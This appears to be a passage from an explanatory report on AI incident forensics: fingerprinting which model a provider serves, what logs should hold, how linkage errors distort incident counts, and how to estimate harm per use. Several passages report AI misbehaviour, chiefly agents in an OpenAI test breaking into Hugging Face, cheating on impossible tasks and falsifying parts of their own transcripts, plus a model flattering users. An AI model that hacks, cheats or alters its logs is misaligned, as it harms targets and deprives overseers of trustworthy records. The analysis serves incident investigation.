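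(times the model gave this answer + 0.1) / (times it was asked + 0.1 × V)

V is one more than the number of different answers from all models. If V is 20, the estimated probability is 0.61 (6.1/10) for X and 0.01 (0.1/10) for Y, so one "petrichor" from an unknown model multiplies the odds for X over Y by 61. For each model, Parikh adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all the unknown model's answers, then chooses the model with the highest total.

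This method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials with 40 answers, and in 28% with five. Some other methods do about as well, although their results aren't directly comparable because the lists of candidates differ. The figures for LLMmap, IRIS and FLIPS come from Parikh's summary, and the last row comes from *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026).

| Method | Evidence used | Accuracy |
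|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Eight specially written questions, 42 model versions | Over 95% |
| IRIS | 16 requests for random choices such as digits, 45 models | 90% |
| Parikh | 40 one-word answers, 94 models | 92.5% |
| FLIPS | Random sequences of two symbols, 237 combinations of model and settings | 96%, or 90% if the right one may be missing from the list |
| *Black-Box Forensics* | A few turns of ordinary conversation | 98% |

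Parikh's result comes from models with no system prompt. Adding a one-line system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Ask Brackwell's prompt would probably be much longer, and it might make the chatbot refuse to name a poet. The method always picks one of the models on its list, even if the real one isn't on it.

A small error rate matters when few providers substitute another model. Suppose 100 providers claim to serve Tern 3 and 99 of them do. A test that is right 92.5% of the time would wrongly flag about seven honest providers and correctly flag at most one dishonest one.

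Parikh used more answers, up to 384 per provider, to check 13 models sold through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Of the 96 offers Parikh could score, 92 matched the advertised model. One sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was Google's Gemma 4. Another fitted the advertised model with reasoning turned off, and the other two mismatches remained unexplained.

Correctly matching the model does not identify its configuration. Of the 92 matching offers, 18 gave measurably different answers from other providers of the same model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, 11 of 15 providers had the model reason before nearly every answer, and three never did.

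Another kind of test compares a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. It can detect smaller differences, such as quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which fingerprinting missed quantized substitutes. But comparison tests can also flag harmless differences. Parikh reports that two such tests wrongly rejected the genuine model 67% and 53% of the time when a provider had added a system prompt. To avoid this, *API-TAIL* (2026) compares the provider with a range of legitimate configurations instead of just one.

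Billing records can reveal hidden instructions. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and customers pay for each one. The question "What is today's date?" was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o, so someone had apparently added over 1,200 tokens to the Grok prompt. Token counts are much weaker evidence of which model is running. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a test based on token counts worked perfectly during development, but on new data it applied to only half the cases and found only half of the true matches among them.

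Fingerprints can also suggest that one model is a fine-tuned copy of another. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match in how they answered Parikh's questions. Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5, and the resemblance is a good reason to ask. But as Parikh notes, it doesn't prove that one model came from the other.

Identifying a system prompt from conversation is harder than identifying the model. *Black-Box Forensics* tested a program for detecting whether conversations came from chatbots with the same prompt, using prompts new to the program. The program ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one 77% of the time, and 94% when it had 50 conversations.

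The main limit for incident work is that a fingerprint identifies the model running when it is taken. One taken on 10 March would identify Tern 3.1, not the version that answered on 2 March. A conversation that the customer saved on 2 March could in principle be tested, but one answer about a drain provides little evidence. If someone had fingerprinted the chatbot every day, the records would show roughly when the model changed. Parikh's whole audit cost $7.20, so regular checks of a few important products would be affordable.

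### What the logs need to contain

Activity logs are the strongest evidence because they record the actual event. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what an incident report should contain and what companies should keep in case an investigator asks:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant extracts without personal details | All inputs and outputs of each model and component, with times and identifiers |
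| System | Exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, a link to public documentation | A log of changes for each new version, training and test records |
| Tools | Name, version and what the tool can do | Each action, its result and any errors |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into an answer.

Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases contain almost none of this information. In the Brackwell case, it may also be split between two companies. Brackwell's logs would hold the system prompt and the catalogue entry for the descaler, while Corvane's would record which weights and servers produced the answer. Someone has to match the two sets of logs, which would be much easier if both recorded the same request number.

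*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses an invented case to show how access affects certainty. The model's provider traces the harmful behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm using the model has only prompts, retrieved documents and tool records, and reaches medium confidence. A regulator without the provider's or the firm's access can show that the behaviour is systematic but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it.

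Providers may also delete logs or never store them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. If Corvane had a 30-day limit, it would delete the record from 2 March on 1 April, before the trade magazine's follow-up and long before the lawsuit.

Investigators may not be allowed to read logs even when they exist. Anthropic's privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, according to the company's report on the 2025 faults (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). The rules protected users but also kept engineers from examining some of the answers they needed to find the faults.

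Even unusually good records can leave some uncertainty about which models caused an incident. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave a small team led by METR, an independent evaluator, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the attack to an internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model (about 5%), but can't rule out a small contribution from other models.

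Most of the transcripts lacked some of the agents' activity. In about 7% of them, agents had also falsified parts of the record. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Logs are therefore strong evidence only if the system under investigation can't alter them. METR also couldn't repeat the events with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Fingerprinting from outside wouldn't have been a substitute, since no public list of fingerprints would include an unreleased model.

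### Was it the model?

News stories about these episodes tend to name the model, but the companies traced most of the faults to something else:

| Episode | What had changed | Did the company blame the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters users, April 2025 | Additional training of GPT-4o | Yes |
| Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Old instructions returned in a code update | No |
| Claude's answers get worse, August–September 2025 | Routing, a server setting and a fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | No |
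| Claude Code gets worse, March–April 2026 | Default reasoning effort, the deletion bug and a system prompt | No |

The table only includes companies that chose to publish explanations, so it doesn't show how common each cause is. It does show that blaming the model can be a mistake. While Claude Code was getting worse, companies that used the same models directly through Anthropic's API weren't affected, so a warning about the models would have been a false alarm. Even for ChatGPT, the label "GPT-4o" is too broad, because OpenAI fixed the problem by returning to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

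Weights and configuration can also cause a fault together. Suppose Tern 3 with Brackwell's old instructions gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations. Changing only the model, to Tern 3.1, raises the rate to two per 1,000, and so does changing only the instructions, but making both changes raises it to 12. If the two effects added up, the rate would be three. Most of the harm comes from the combination, so an accurate record has to name the deployment.

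In the Hugging Face case, many of the agents had been given tasks they could not complete as instructed, and METR thinks this led them to look for ways to cheat. For the test, OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Customers therefore had the same model version in a different deployment, so the incident is only indirect evidence about the risk to them.

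### Matching by intended use

Identifying the exact model, version and configuration may be unnecessary for someone who only wants to know which past harms could happen again. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls the name of the tool or vendor the "least reliable" link for that purpose. A popular model is linked to incidents from many unrelated uses, most of which don't matter to a particular deployer. A company can also repeat a known mistake with a different model.

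They recommend comparing intended uses. In a method developed by Trustible, a company that sells software for managing AI risks, a language model writes a short statement of the AI system's purpose for each incident, as if the system had not yet gone into service. It writes a similar statement for each AI system a customer has listed. A program turns the statements into vectors and looks for similar ones, much as Russo and colleagues' program does with reports. An incident in which a coding assistant copied unlicensed code can then serve as a warning to a company whose coding assistant uses a different model.

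This also works when deployers keep technical details secret, since it needs only a description of the system's purpose. But Kornilova and colleagues give no figures for how often the matches are useful, and they warn that the generated statements may misrepresent a system. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the AIID, although the post says Trustible didn't pay for it.

Their argument is strongest for deployers. Oldmere could have learned from the Brackwell incident even if its own chatbot had used a rival's model, because both chatbots advise shoppers about household products. The argument is weaker for faults that spread with a model version. The GPT-4o update could flatter a student asking about an essay as easily as a patient asking about medication. Matching by intended use would separate those two complaints, even though the same weights produced both.

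## How do linkage errors distort the counts used in policy?

Few policymakers read individual incident records. Most see yearly totals, trends and each company's share of incidents, and these figures include any mistakes that editors and programs made when linking the reports.

Both the Brackwell and the Oldmere chatbots ran on Corvane's model, Tern. A correct database would therefore hold two incidents, both with Corvane as developer. One mistake changes the figures as follows:

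| Mistake | Incidents | Corvane's incidents | Corvane's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Missed match: the newspaper's and the technology site's stories about Brackwell stay apart | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| False match: both customers end up in one entry | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Wrong attribution: an editor lists a rival as the developer of Oldmere's chatbot | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The missed match inflates the total by adding a duplicate incident with no known developer. This lowers Corvane's share, even though everything recorded about Corvane in the database is true. The false match leaves a victim out of the count. The wrong attribution counts one harm against the wrong company but doesn't change the total.

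In a large database, some of these errors cancel out, but the rest distort trends unless they stay in proportion to the true number of incidents. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year, missed matches add 150 duplicates, and false matches erase 50 incidents. The database shows 1,100, which is 10% too many. The next year there are again 1,000 incidents and false matches again erase 50, but newspapers write more about each incident and the duplicates rise to 400. The database now shows 1,350, a 23% increase, although the true number has not changed.

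### Which counts do policy documents use?

The best-known count comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These figures come from the AIID, where editors have already grouped the reports into incidents. A second chart uses the OECD monitor, which peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. The monitor's monthly average is therefore almost as high as the AIID's total for all of 2025.

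Stanford HAI notes that both databases show a sharp increase. But their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the two databases probably draw on many of the same news stories.

Duplicates are unlikely to explain the whole rise in the AIID from 2024 to 2025. If 2024 had none, 129 of the 362 entries for 2025 (36%) would have to be duplicates, even though the database's editors check new reports against existing incidents. Late additions are a more realistic problem, since editors keep adding incidents to past years.

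*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, combines figures from two editions of the AI Index: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It concludes that documented "AI harm incidents" have more than doubled since 2023. If editors had since added 40 incidents to the 2024 count, the rise from 2024 to 2025 would be 33% instead of 55%, although the 2025 count will probably grow too. A fair comparison would use counts taken the same length of time after each year ended. The AIID also accepts near-harms, so not every incident in the total is a harm.

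Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes figures from an earlier edition of the AI Index. Someone who finds the same trend on that website, in the AI Index and in a research paper is seeing the same count each time.

Other documents use other units:

| Document | Source of the count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
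| AI Index, first chart | AIID | Incidents per year |
| AI Index, second chart | OECD monitor | Incidents per month, without hazards |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | OECD monitor | "Content generation" events per month |
| OECD's paper on trends | OECD monitor | Each theme's share of media coverage |
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | AIID, company reports and lawsuits | An index of harms, blocked misuse and legal claims |

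The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses its chart to show that reported incidents are rising. The chart appears in a section on AI-generated content and crime, but the category covers more than crime. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, used the category as one of two filters when they looked for chatbots that had mishandled conversations about self-harm. The caption also switches between "events" and "incidents" without specifying whether hazards are included.

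The report qualifies the chart by noting that systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms is limited, and that some victims may be too embarrassed to come forward. There is no reason to expect the resulting undercount to equal the overcount from duplicates.

In November 2024 the OECD monitor replaced its older machine-learning method with language models, and the OECD says it is relabelling earlier entries. Until it finishes, a chart of the monitor's counts that spans the change may mix results from the two methods.

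A false match can also make the monitor label an incident as a hazard. The monitor gives each entry the most common classification among its articles. Suppose an entry has one article about a real injury, and the program wrongly adds two articles about the danger of such injuries. The monitor then labels the entry a hazard, and any chart that counts only incidents omits the injury.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage instead of totals. Duplicates leave these shares unchanged only if they occur at the same rate in every theme, and a theme with many long lawsuits will probably have more of them. The choice of denominator also matters. The OECD says on its incident monitor's page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

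*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, combines AIID incidents, lawsuits, and misuse that companies blocked into one index. If the Brackwell customer sues, the index could count his case twice, as an incident and as a lawsuit. The report calls the index a "very noisy signal" of how often AI goes wrong.

### From 77 entries to three cases

Mengesha and colleagues counted cases in which people in the United States sought support from an AI system and it encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite reports, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

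The growth from 2024 to 2025 depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases in those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms in those AIID incidents, as assessed by a language model | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000–55,000 times |
| Conversations, estimated from company data and surveys | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

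The first two rows show that the bias in the monitor's counts changed between years, from eight entries per individual case in 2024 to about 26 in 2025. This is a problem for a common defence of incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because biases cancel when two periods are compared, but that requires the biases to be stable. With only one case in 2024 and three in 2025, the true growth is very uncertain, but the ninefold rise in entries clearly doesn't show a ninefold rise in cases.

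In the AIID, composite reports distorted the count. Of the 12 incidents for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave bad answers, and three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a study of harmful chatbot personas. The OpenAI statement and the persona study account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

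Such a range mixes different things. The number of users who show signs of suicidal thoughts differs from the number to whom the chatbot responded badly. A composite's numbers shouldn't be added to counts of individual cases, but it can still be valuable evidence. OpenAI's figures, for example, helped Mengesha and colleagues reach their estimate of millions of conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database with duplicates usually gives a reasonable lower bound on harm, because so much harm goes unreported. This is convincing for bad answers in private conversations, but less so for harms that are rare and almost always make the news, such as deaths in driverless taxis. Duplicate reports of such harms could push the count above the true number.

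### Why one correction factor won't do

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, RiskNet, which builds incidents from raw news, produced 476 clusters for 351 true incidents, a ratio of 1.36. If the same ratio held for the full collection, correcting its 54,386 clusters for duplication would give about 40,000 incidents.

That figure could be much too high or much too low, because the test used only incidents from curated databases. In the full collection, which is much larger, false matches between similar stories may merge more separate incidents. There may also be more articles about each incident, which would give the program more chances to split one incident into several.

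The ratio also reflects only the net effect of splitting and wrong mergers. The total of 476 clusters could result from splitting adding 125 and wrong mergers removing none, or from splitting adding 175 and wrong mergers removing 50. The second collection would be much less reliable.

Even a ratio of entries to incidents that is right on average can be wrong for particular companies. An incident with only one report can't be split into several entries. Suppose a famous company and an obscure one each have 100 incidents, but the famous company has two entries per incident and the obscure one has one. That makes 300 entries for 200 incidents, a ratio of 1.5. Dividing both companies' counts by 1.5 corrects the total, but the famous company still appears to have twice as many incidents as the obscure one.

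An audited sample is a better way to correct a total. Someone draws entries at random, searches the whole database for duplicates of each, and gives every sampled entry a value of one divided by the number of entries about its incident. Suppose the database has 10,000 entries and the auditor samples 100:

| Entries about the same incident | Sampled entries | Value of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
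| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 1/2 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 1/4 | 5 |

The sum is 65, so the 10,000 entries describe about 6,500 incidents. Sampling error makes the plausible range about 5,900 to 7,100. Composite reports would get a value of zero.

An auditor checking a 1% sample of 100 entries for duplicates needs to search the whole database for matches. An entry's duplicate will usually be outside the sample, so comparing the 100 entries only with each other would reveal hardly any.

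The method assumes that the auditor finds every duplicate and that each entry describes only one incident. To find victims left out of the count because their reports were falsely matched to another incident, the auditor also has to read the reports inside each sampled entry. Auditors must agree in advance on what counts as one incident, or they will get different totals from the same sample.

### Sharing out the unknowns

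Missing company names distort comparisons between companies when reports name some companies more often than others. Suppose companies A and B each cause 100 incidents, but reports name A in 90% of its incidents and B in only 50%, perhaps because A is better known. The database then shows 90 incidents for A, 50 for B and 60 with no company, so A seems to cause 1.8 times as many incidents as B.

Sharing out the 60 unknowns in proportion to the known incidents does not correct the comparison. A gets about 39 of them and B gets 21, for totals of 129 and 71, so the table looks complete but the ratio is still 1.8. The method assumes that reports name both companies at the same rate, when in fact 50 of the 60 unknowns belong to B.

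Giving each company a range shows the uncertainty better. A has 90 incidents if none of the unknowns belong to it and 150 if all of them do. B has between 50 and 110. The ranges overlap, so the database can't show which company caused more incidents.

Bounds on a developer's share of incidents can be wide. In the invented reconstruction of the MIT Risk Repository's figures, 112 of 1,000 incidents named OpenAI and 480 named no developer, so OpenAI's share could be from 11% to 59%. Even this range assumes that all the names in the database are correct.

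To narrow the bounds, someone has to find out how often reports of each company's incidents name it. If an audit with access to company logs found rates of 90% for A and 50% for B, dividing their counts of 90 and 50 by those rates would give the true 100 for each. But a small audit would measure the rates imprecisely. If auditors checked 50 of B's incidents and found B named in 25, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, and the estimate for B would range from 78 to 139.

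A misclassification matrix extends this to names that are wrong as well as missing. Each row shows what the database says about incidents that one company really caused:

| True company | Database names A | Database names B | Database names nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Suppose this database lists 90 incidents for A and 55 for B. Writing *a* and *b* for the true numbers, the matrix gives two equations:

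0.80*a* + 0.10*b* = 90

0.05*a* + 0.50*b* = 55

The solution is 100 incidents for each company. The calculation assumes that percentages from an audited sample hold for every other incident, which may not be true. Percentages from an audit of chatbot complaints, for example, are a poor guide to deepfake scams, where company names are missing more often. The method also assumes that A and B are the only companies involved. Adding more companies requires more rows in the matrix and a larger audit.

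Companies' totals can add up to more than the number of incidents even when every link is correct. If a database counts the Brackwell incident under both its developer, Corvane, and its deployer, Brackwell, the incident appears in two companies' totals. Suppose 100 incidents each have a known developer and deployer, and these are different companies in 40 of them. The companies' totals then add up to 140, and their shares to 140%.

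Company shares that add up to 140% are fine in a table headed "share of incidents involving each company", but a pie chart of them would be wrong. Dividing by the 140 company mentions instead of the 100 incidents makes the shares add up to 100%, but they become shares of mentions. A company involved in 30 incidents would then have a share of 21% instead of 30%.

### Estimating incidents that nobody listed

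Two overlapping databases can also help estimate how many incidents are in neither. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then making a second catch. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) uses a second list in place of the second catch.

Suppose one database lists 400 incidents from a given year, another lists 300, and 60 are in both. The first database therefore contains 60 of the second one's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there must be 2,000 in total. In general:

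estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number in both

This estimate is very sensitive to missed matches. If a program finds only 45 of the 60 incidents that appear in both lists, the estimated total rises from 2,000 to 2,667, an error of 33%. The same 15 missed links raise the number of incidents in the combined list from 640 to 655, an error of about 2%.

False matches push the estimate down. Of the 400 incidents in the first list, 340 have no partner in the second. If the program wrongly links 5% of those, it adds 17 false links to the 45 true ones. This raises the overlap to 62 and gives an estimate of 1,935, which is close to the truth even though more than a quarter of the links are wrong. When the lists are short compared with the true total, a larger share of records has no partner, so even a small rate of false matches can distort the estimate more.

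Perfect linkage is one of five assumptions that Račinskij names. Another is that the number of incidents doesn't change between the two lists. Appearing on one list must also not affect the chance of appearing on the other. All incidents must have the same chance of inclusion on at least one list, or their chances on the two lists must be unrelated. Finally, neither list may contain duplicates or events that don't belong.

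AI incident databases fit these assumptions badly. A famous incident is likely to be in both lists, while an obscure one may be in neither. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 incidents are famous. The first list has 300 of these and the second has 250, so about 150 are in both. The lists also contain 100 and 50 of the 1,500 obscure incidents, with about three in common. The lists still have 400 and 300 entries, but the overlap is now 153 and the estimate is about 780. Perfect linkage wouldn't correct this error. Missing a quarter of the links would raise the estimate to about 1,040, which is closer to 2,000 only by accident.

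Where the other assumptions hold, an audit can correct for linkage errors. Ding and Fienberg proposed in 1994 that experts carefully rematch a sample of records to find out how often the program misses true links and makes false ones. Račinskij's simpler version adds the estimated number of missed links to the observed overlap and subtracts the estimated number of false ones.

Suppose experts recheck 80 of the 400 incidents in the first list and find three missed links and no false ones. That implies 15 missed links across all 400, which raises the overlap from 45 to 60 and returns the estimate to 2,000. By chance, the sample could easily have contained one missed link, which would have given an estimate of 2,400, or five, which would have given about 1,710.

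Račinskij tested the correction on simulated populations of 1,000. Linkage errors made the ordinary estimates up to 4.5% too high on average. The correction removed almost all of this bias, but the corrected estimates had roughly two to five times as much random error as estimates made with perfect linkage. His lists covered at least 70% of the population, far more than an AI incident database is likely to cover.

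Correcting for linkage errors does not always make an estimate more accurate. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) compares several corrections on simulated data in which the uncorrected estimates were 4% to 6% too low. Ding and Fienberg's method left them just under 2% too high. Newer models that need no manual rematching came within about half a percent of the true value. But in one set of simulations, another correction increased the error from 5% to almost 8%.

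### When linked records feed a regression

Researchers may also link incidents to other data to look for causes. Suppose one file gives how many weeks each company tested a system before launch, and another gives a severity score for each incident. A regression fits a straight line through the linked records, and its slope shows how severity changes with each extra week of testing. Say the true slope is −2 points a week.

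Now suppose 80% of the links are right and the others join incidents to random systems. The correct links have a slope of −2, while the random links have a slope of about zero because one system's testing doesn't predict another system's accident. The overall slope is 80% of −2, or −1.6, so testing appears less useful than it is.

Statisticians have known about this problem since a 1965 paper by Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan, according to *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data* (2020). If the share of correct links is known and the wrong links are random, dividing the slope by that share, here 0.8, recovers the true value.

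Wrong links between incident records are rarely random, though. A program is more likely to confuse two chatbots from the same company, which may have had similar testing. If wrong links preserve half of the true relationship, the measured slope is −1.8. Dividing that by 0.8 gives −2.25, which exaggerates the benefit of testing.

Scheuren and Winkler's 1993 correction estimates the bias from the match probabilities of individual pairs, instead of one overall rate, and subtracts it. *Optimal Estimating Equation for Logistic Regression with Linked Data* (2017) explains that Lahiri and Larsen (2005) improved on this correction for files in which every record has exactly one partner. Their method adjusts the data before fitting the regression. For example, if an incident linked to a system with ten weeks of testing has a 20% chance of belonging to one with five weeks, the regression uses a weighted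 average of nine weeks.

These corrections need accurate probabilities, which incident data may not provide, for example if the linkage program has counted the same fact twice. Incident reports also don't match systems one to one, since one system can cause many incidents and most systems have no recorded incidents.

Many methods also assume that the chance of a correct link depends only on the fields used for matching, not on the variables under study. Kamat and Gutman (2024) call this strongly non-informative linkage in *Analysis of Linked Files*. The assumption fails if severe incidents are linked more reliably than minor ones with equally complete records. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) offers an adjustment for such cases. In its test, which deliberately mismatched some records, ignoring the mismatches again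 made the estimated regression slope much too flat.

Some methods work with little or no information about how the records were linked. *A General Framework for Regression with Mismatched Data Based on Mixture Modeling* (2023) treats the file as a mixture of correct and wrong links and estimates which links are wrong, partly from how well each record fits the overall pattern. This works best when the true relationship between the variables is strong, so that wrong links stand out. It can't correct a count of incidents, because a count has no pattern to fit.

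Missed matches need separate treatment because they remove records from the analysis. Kamat and Gutman note that this makes estimates less precise and can bias them if some groups are harder to link. If incidents at small deployers mostly fail to link, the regression mainly describes large deployers, and adjusting for false matches will not correct that.

### Keeping the doubtful links

Researchers can also use multiple imputation instead of settling on one set of links. A program makes several complete versions of the linked data, and a link with a 70% probability appears in about 70% of them. The researcher repeats the analysis on each version and combines the results. *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage* (2025) does this for regressions and also allows for some false links within each version.

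The same idea works for counts. Suppose five versions of a database give Corvane 12, 15, 13, 18 and 12 incidents. The average is 14. The variance between the versions is 6.5, which the standard formula multiplies by 1 + 1/5 because there are only five versions. The square root is 2.8, so the count is 14, give or take about three. A single "best" version might have shown 12 or 18, with no measure of the uncertainty.

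Each version has to be a complete grouping of the reports. If the program drew every pair separately, it could produce chains of links that don't determine the number of incidents. If the probabilities are wrong, all the versions will share the same bias.

People who link records often don't publish the information others need to correct for linkage errors. *On linkage bias-correction for estimators using iterated bootstraps* (2025) corrects estimates by simulating the linkage many times, with Australian labour surveys as its main example. The method needs the m and u probabilities used to calculate match weights, which, according to the paper, statistics offices don't currently publish. AIID editors link reports by reading them, so they have no such probabilities to publish, but they could mark the links they were unsure about.

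Even a simple mark on possible duplicates would be useful. If editors marked 80 of a database's 1,080 entries this way, a policy document could report between 1,000 and 1,080 incidents. That range wouldn't cover mistakes the editors never suspected, but it would show how much of a small yearly rise could come from doubtful links.

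## Can incident counts show that one model is more harmful than another?

Even if editors linked every report to the right incident and model version, a model could have the most incidents on file and still be the safest. The number of incidents in a database is roughly a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

The amount of use, or exposure, might be a number of conversations, miles or decisions. Only the second quantity describes how harmful the model is. Here is an invented comparison between Tern and a smaller rival, Quill:

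| | Tern | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a year | 100 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 2 | 5 |
| Harms | 200 | 50 |
| Share that someone notices and reports | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 10 |

Quill is 2.5 times as harmful per conversation, but Tern has twice as many recorded incidents because people use it ten times as much. Dividing by the number of conversations ranks the models correctly, at 0.2 recorded incidents per million conversations for Tern and 1 for Quill. But these rates make Quill look five times as harmful, because a larger share of its harms reached the database. If 4% of Quill's harms had been recorded, it would have had two incidents and the same recorded rate as Tern.

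Counts this small also vary a lot by chance. Ten incidents in one year are consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 5 to 18 a year.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues designed a framework for separating these quantities. It starts with a question that specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For Brackwell's chatbot, the question could be: among conversations with Ask Brackwell (subject) in which a customer asks about cleaning products (opportunity), how many include advice to mix dangerous chemicals (risk event) per year (timeframe)? Without a fixed question, one analyst might count injuries per customer while another counts bad answers per conversation.

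The analyst then estimates the number of risk events and the number of opportunities in each of two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. Under the framework, the analyst gives no estimate if the range spans more than a factor of 100. Incident databases mainly provide a minimum count.

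The two trends together determine the classification:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish either trend, the result is "Unclassifiable". The labels describe only the direction of the trend. Even when the trend is "Mitigating", the number of people harmed can rise every year if use grows faster than the risk per use falls.

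Driverless cars are a fairly easy case, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. The framework gave "Mitigating" a 91% probability.

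The 2025 mileage is the weakest figure. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 crash rate at about 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the choice of estimate doesn't change the direction of the trend.

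Comparing companies is harder than comparing years. Waymo accounted for 68% of the crash reports but about 49% of the industry's miles, which would give it 2.2 times as many reported crashes per mile as the other companies combined. This doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous, because the two shares may cover different periods and the companies may drive on different kinds of road.

Manufacturers may also differ in how many of their crashes they notice. When NHTSA released its first crash data in 2022, it warned that the figures "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". NHTSA had no mileage or fleet sizes, and some manufacturers received crash data automatically from their cars while others relied more on complaints. The problem is worse for driver-assistance systems in private cars. NHTSA notes in its summary report on these systems that a manufacturer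 may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was still asking NHTSA to require standardised reports of miles travelled.

A stable reporting bias cancels out when we compare two periods, but not when we compare two companies, because one company may attract far more press attention than the other in every period.

The framework often cannot classify deliberate harms. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people scammers approached with deepfakes. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classed deepfake investment scams as "Unclassifiable".

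### Did chatbots become safer for people at risk of self-harm?

Mengesha and colleagues' main case is their question about chatbots and self-harm. Because the OECD monitor contained only four individual cases for the two years, they used company data and surveys to estimate how many conversations involved suicide or self-harm, and in how many of them the chatbot replied badly:

1. They estimated how many people in the United States used any AI chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
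2. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, which is the exposure.
3. They multiplied each month's conversations by an estimated share of bad replies: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

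Harmful conversations therefore rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled. Harm per conversation fell from 60% to 33%, or to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives roughly the right result.)

That fall depends mainly on the share of bad replies and on how the conversations were spread over the year. The user numbers and the 0.15% have little influence, because doubling either one throughout would double both harm and exposure and leave their ratio unchanged. If the number of users grew steadily, about 44% of the 2025 conversations took place by July, 20% in August and September, and 36% after that. The average share of bad replies is then 0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8%, or about 33%.

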